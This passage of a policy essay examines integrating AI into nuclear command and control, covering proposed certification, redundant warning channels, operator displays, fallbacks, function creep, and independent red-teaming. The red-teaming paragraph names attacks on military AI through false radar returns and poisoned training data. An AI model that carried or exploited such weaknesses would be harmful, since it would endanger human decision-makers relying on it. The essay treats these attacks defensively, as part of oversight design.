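Hays proposes a separate authority to certify AI for nuclear command, drawing on the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, research centres and independent civilians. A program would need a new certificate whenever it or its surroundings changed materially. This rule would conflict with the Defense Innovation Unit's wish for software that keeps learning while in use. The authority would have to recertify such a program constantly, or somebody would have to decide which changes were too small to require a new certificate.

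The certification authority is one of Hays's wider proposals for governing AI. For the modernisation of nuclear command itself, his study makes six recommendations:

- Put resilience and redundancy ahead of speed.
- Build systems that people can understand and outsiders can audit.
- Give people a real part in decisions, beyond nominal approval.
- Protect the software against hackers and deception.
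- Prepare for encounters between rival countries' AI systems.
- Use AI to adapt nuclear plans and to assess the damage after an attack.

The last recommendation is much bolder than the others. After a first strike, AI might help commanders work out which forces had survived and which radio links still worked. They would need this information badly and might have few people left to gather it. But the stakes would be enormous, time would be short and there would be little ground truth, so this use would fail at least three of Lin's conditions. Hays himself warns that without firm limits, such tools could lead to automated escalation.

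The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank headed by Philip Reiner, is trying to bring the different professions together. Its 2025 workshop found an urgent need for realistic war games to test decision-support tools under stress. The institute's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) lists the programme's four current working groups, which cover competition between states, views from other countries, technical development, and rules. Eighty-three people attended a plenary meeting in May 2026, and the institute planned to deliver final recommendations by late 2026.

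Shanahan sits on the programme's executive committee with Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The committee also includes people from the Pentagon, Strategic Command and industry, which should make its advice practical and get it to the people who buy the systems. But its stated task is to recommend how to integrate AI, so it may find it hard to conclude that some of the work should stop. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) instead recommends that the European Union commission research to identify the high-risk uses.

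### Safeguards and their gaps

Before giving a new program any authority, a command can run it for years beside the existing one and send its results only to engineers. This would expose faults that appear only in real conditions, such as an unusual reflection of sunlight, before they could alarm anyone. Hruby and Miller also recommend watching how AI fails in less dangerous military systems first. But a trial without an attack can't show whether the program would detect one, and proving a very low rate of false alarms would take decades. The trial also leaves out the officers, who may behave differently once the program's answer appears on their screens.

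Keeping one warning channel free of AI protects against a single fault that corrupts every sensor report, much as the direct sensor lines protected officers from a false display in 1979. But if the AI channel shows an attack and the other shows nothing, the AI could be raising a false alarm or detecting faint tracks that the other channel missed. Commanders would need to agree in advance which channel to believe, and a rule that always favoured the channel without AI would lose much of the benefit of adding AI.

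Russia has a human version of the separate channel. Hruby and Miller write that when the Russian system registers a launch, an automatic warning goes to the leadership. The duty officer reports by another route and can argue that the warning is a mistake and should go no further. An officer with only a "confirm" button could not report such doubts. The objection may still arrive after the warning has influenced the leaders, and its strength depends on what evidence the officer can see.

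Hays also proposes building three independent AI systems. One would run every day, while the other two would stay isolated until a crisis, when their recommendations would be used to check the first system's. He wants leaders to see any disagreement instead of a single merged answer. This would help if one system had been hacked or had an unusual flaw, but it would help less if all three had been trained on the same simulated attacks. The two reserve systems would also have had the least exposure to real conditions, and officers would first use them in earnest during a crisis.

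A screen that shows only "attack, 97 per cent" encourages automation bias. A better one would also show the original tracks, other explanations for them, and the program's assumed probability of an attack before the alarm. The officer would still need the time and training to interpret this information. For political leaders, Hays suggests a display that sets out the trade-offs between several responses, including diplomatic ones, instead of a yes or a no.

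Shanahan proposes a disclosure rule for AI that would otherwise enter a nuclear assessment unnoticed, such as a program used several offices away to label trucks. The rule would work while disclosures were rare. Once nearly every assessment carried one, readers would ignore it unless it named the program, its version and the sources it had used. Hays would add a shared record, inspired by Wikipedia, in which cleared users could flag and correct mistakes and see earlier versions. If someone found that a program had mislabelled the trucks, staff could trace the reports that had repeated the error. Hays expects corrections to take minutes to hours, which is fast enough for planning but too slow for missile warning.

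Hostile testing, or red-teaming, looks for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, for example with false radar returns or poisoned training data. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes testing against a range of known attacks, but an enemy would prefer to use one the testers don't know about. The testers also need to be independent, because a contractor's own team has a reason to stop looking once the product passes, and the team's report is of little use if the purchasing office can ignore it.

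A fallback, such as an older program, a printed checklist or a telephone line, lets staff keep working when the AI breaks down or has to be switched off. It doesn't help when the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence, because staff won't switch to the fallback unless they notice the error. Staff also become worse at using the fallback without practice. A command could turn the AI off unannounced one day a month to test whether staff can manage without it, though it would have to keep up a real watch for missiles during the test.

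### Whether the caution would last

One objection is that safeguards fail when people are in a hurry. An officer with four minutes to act may skip a check of the raw data that takes three. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a panellist at the 2026 roundtable argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels are slow. Yet much of the Pentagon's interest in AI is in removing delay. Safeguards built into the wiring, such as an AI-free channel, should survive a crisis better than those that people must choose to use. Such a channel is more likely to be cut in peacetime to save money, because it nearly always agrees with the AI channel.

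The shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988 shows how hard it is to design systems for people under pressure. Hays cites it as a case of automation leaving too little time for thought, while Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of a crew overruling a correct machine. Both may be right, since people in a hurry can reject good information as easily as they accept bad information. A safeguard that only encouraged the crew to doubt the machine would not have saved the airliner.

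Low-risk uses can also build dependence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants in the 2025 workshop worried that people who relied heavily on machines would lose skills and panic if the machines failed. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command, concludes that staff must keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to work when systems degrade. Predictive maintenance passes Lin's test of separability because crews can return to fixed service dates. But after 15 years, the people who knew how to plan that work may have retired. The table's entry for predictive maintenance would then change from yes to no, even if the software stayed the same.

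Dependence can lead to function creep, in which people use a tool for more sensitive work than it was approved for. Suppose engineers install a program that monitors a warning radar and reports when it needs repair, a use that Hays rates as low-risk. One night the radar shows incoming missiles. The duty officer checks the program to see whether the radar is working properly, and it indicates a probable fault. A maintenance tool is now helping the officer decide whether an attack is real. Nobody has tested it for that purpose, even though nobody has changed its code or broken a rule.

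The Federation of American Scientists lists preventing function creep among its policy options. One way would be to certify each program for a named task and a named group of users, and to treat any other use as a new application. But in the radar example, it would be hard to forbid an officer to look at a fault report during an alarm, and it might be wrong to, since the radar could really be broken. It would be safer to assume from the start that warning officers will see the program's output, and to test the program to the standard that use requires. Many supposedly low-risk uses would then become more expensive, and some would no longer be worth having. This difficulty supports the argument for total exclusion, that low-risk uses are never as separate from high-risk ones as they look.

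A third objection is that old systems may be safer because they are simple. Engineers have had decades to learn their faults, and a machine that has never been connected to the internet is hard to hack remotely. This is a reasonable point, but old machines also fail, as the cheap chip did in 1980. Hruby and Miller note that even systems believed to have no outside connection could have weaknesses that let an attacker in. Parts also wear out and the people who can repair them leave, so the government has to replace the equipment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* argues that modernisation should emphasise innovation instead of replacing Cold War designs like for like.

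This reply is a better argument for new equipment than for AI. A new radio can run on hand-written rules, and a new warning centre can use modern computers without a neural network. The Federation of American Scientists workshop recommended comparing AI with simpler upgrades, reorganisation and changes of doctrine before adopting it. Hruby and Miller describe one such change of doctrine, "decide under attack", which the retired admiral James Winnefeld proposed. While missiles appeared to be on their way, the President would decide what should happen if nuclear explosions followed and he was killed. The forces would carry out that decision only after confirming several explosions and waiting some hours. If a President could rely on this arrangement, a false track would be much less dangerous, whichever program produced it.

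The reply is strongest for network defence, because attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in the new digital equipment. Hruby and Miller think AI may be necessary to defend a modernised system, even though it gives attackers another target. A government that left AI out would still face enemies who use it. The government could, however, limit its defensive AI to raising alerts and leave the response to a person.
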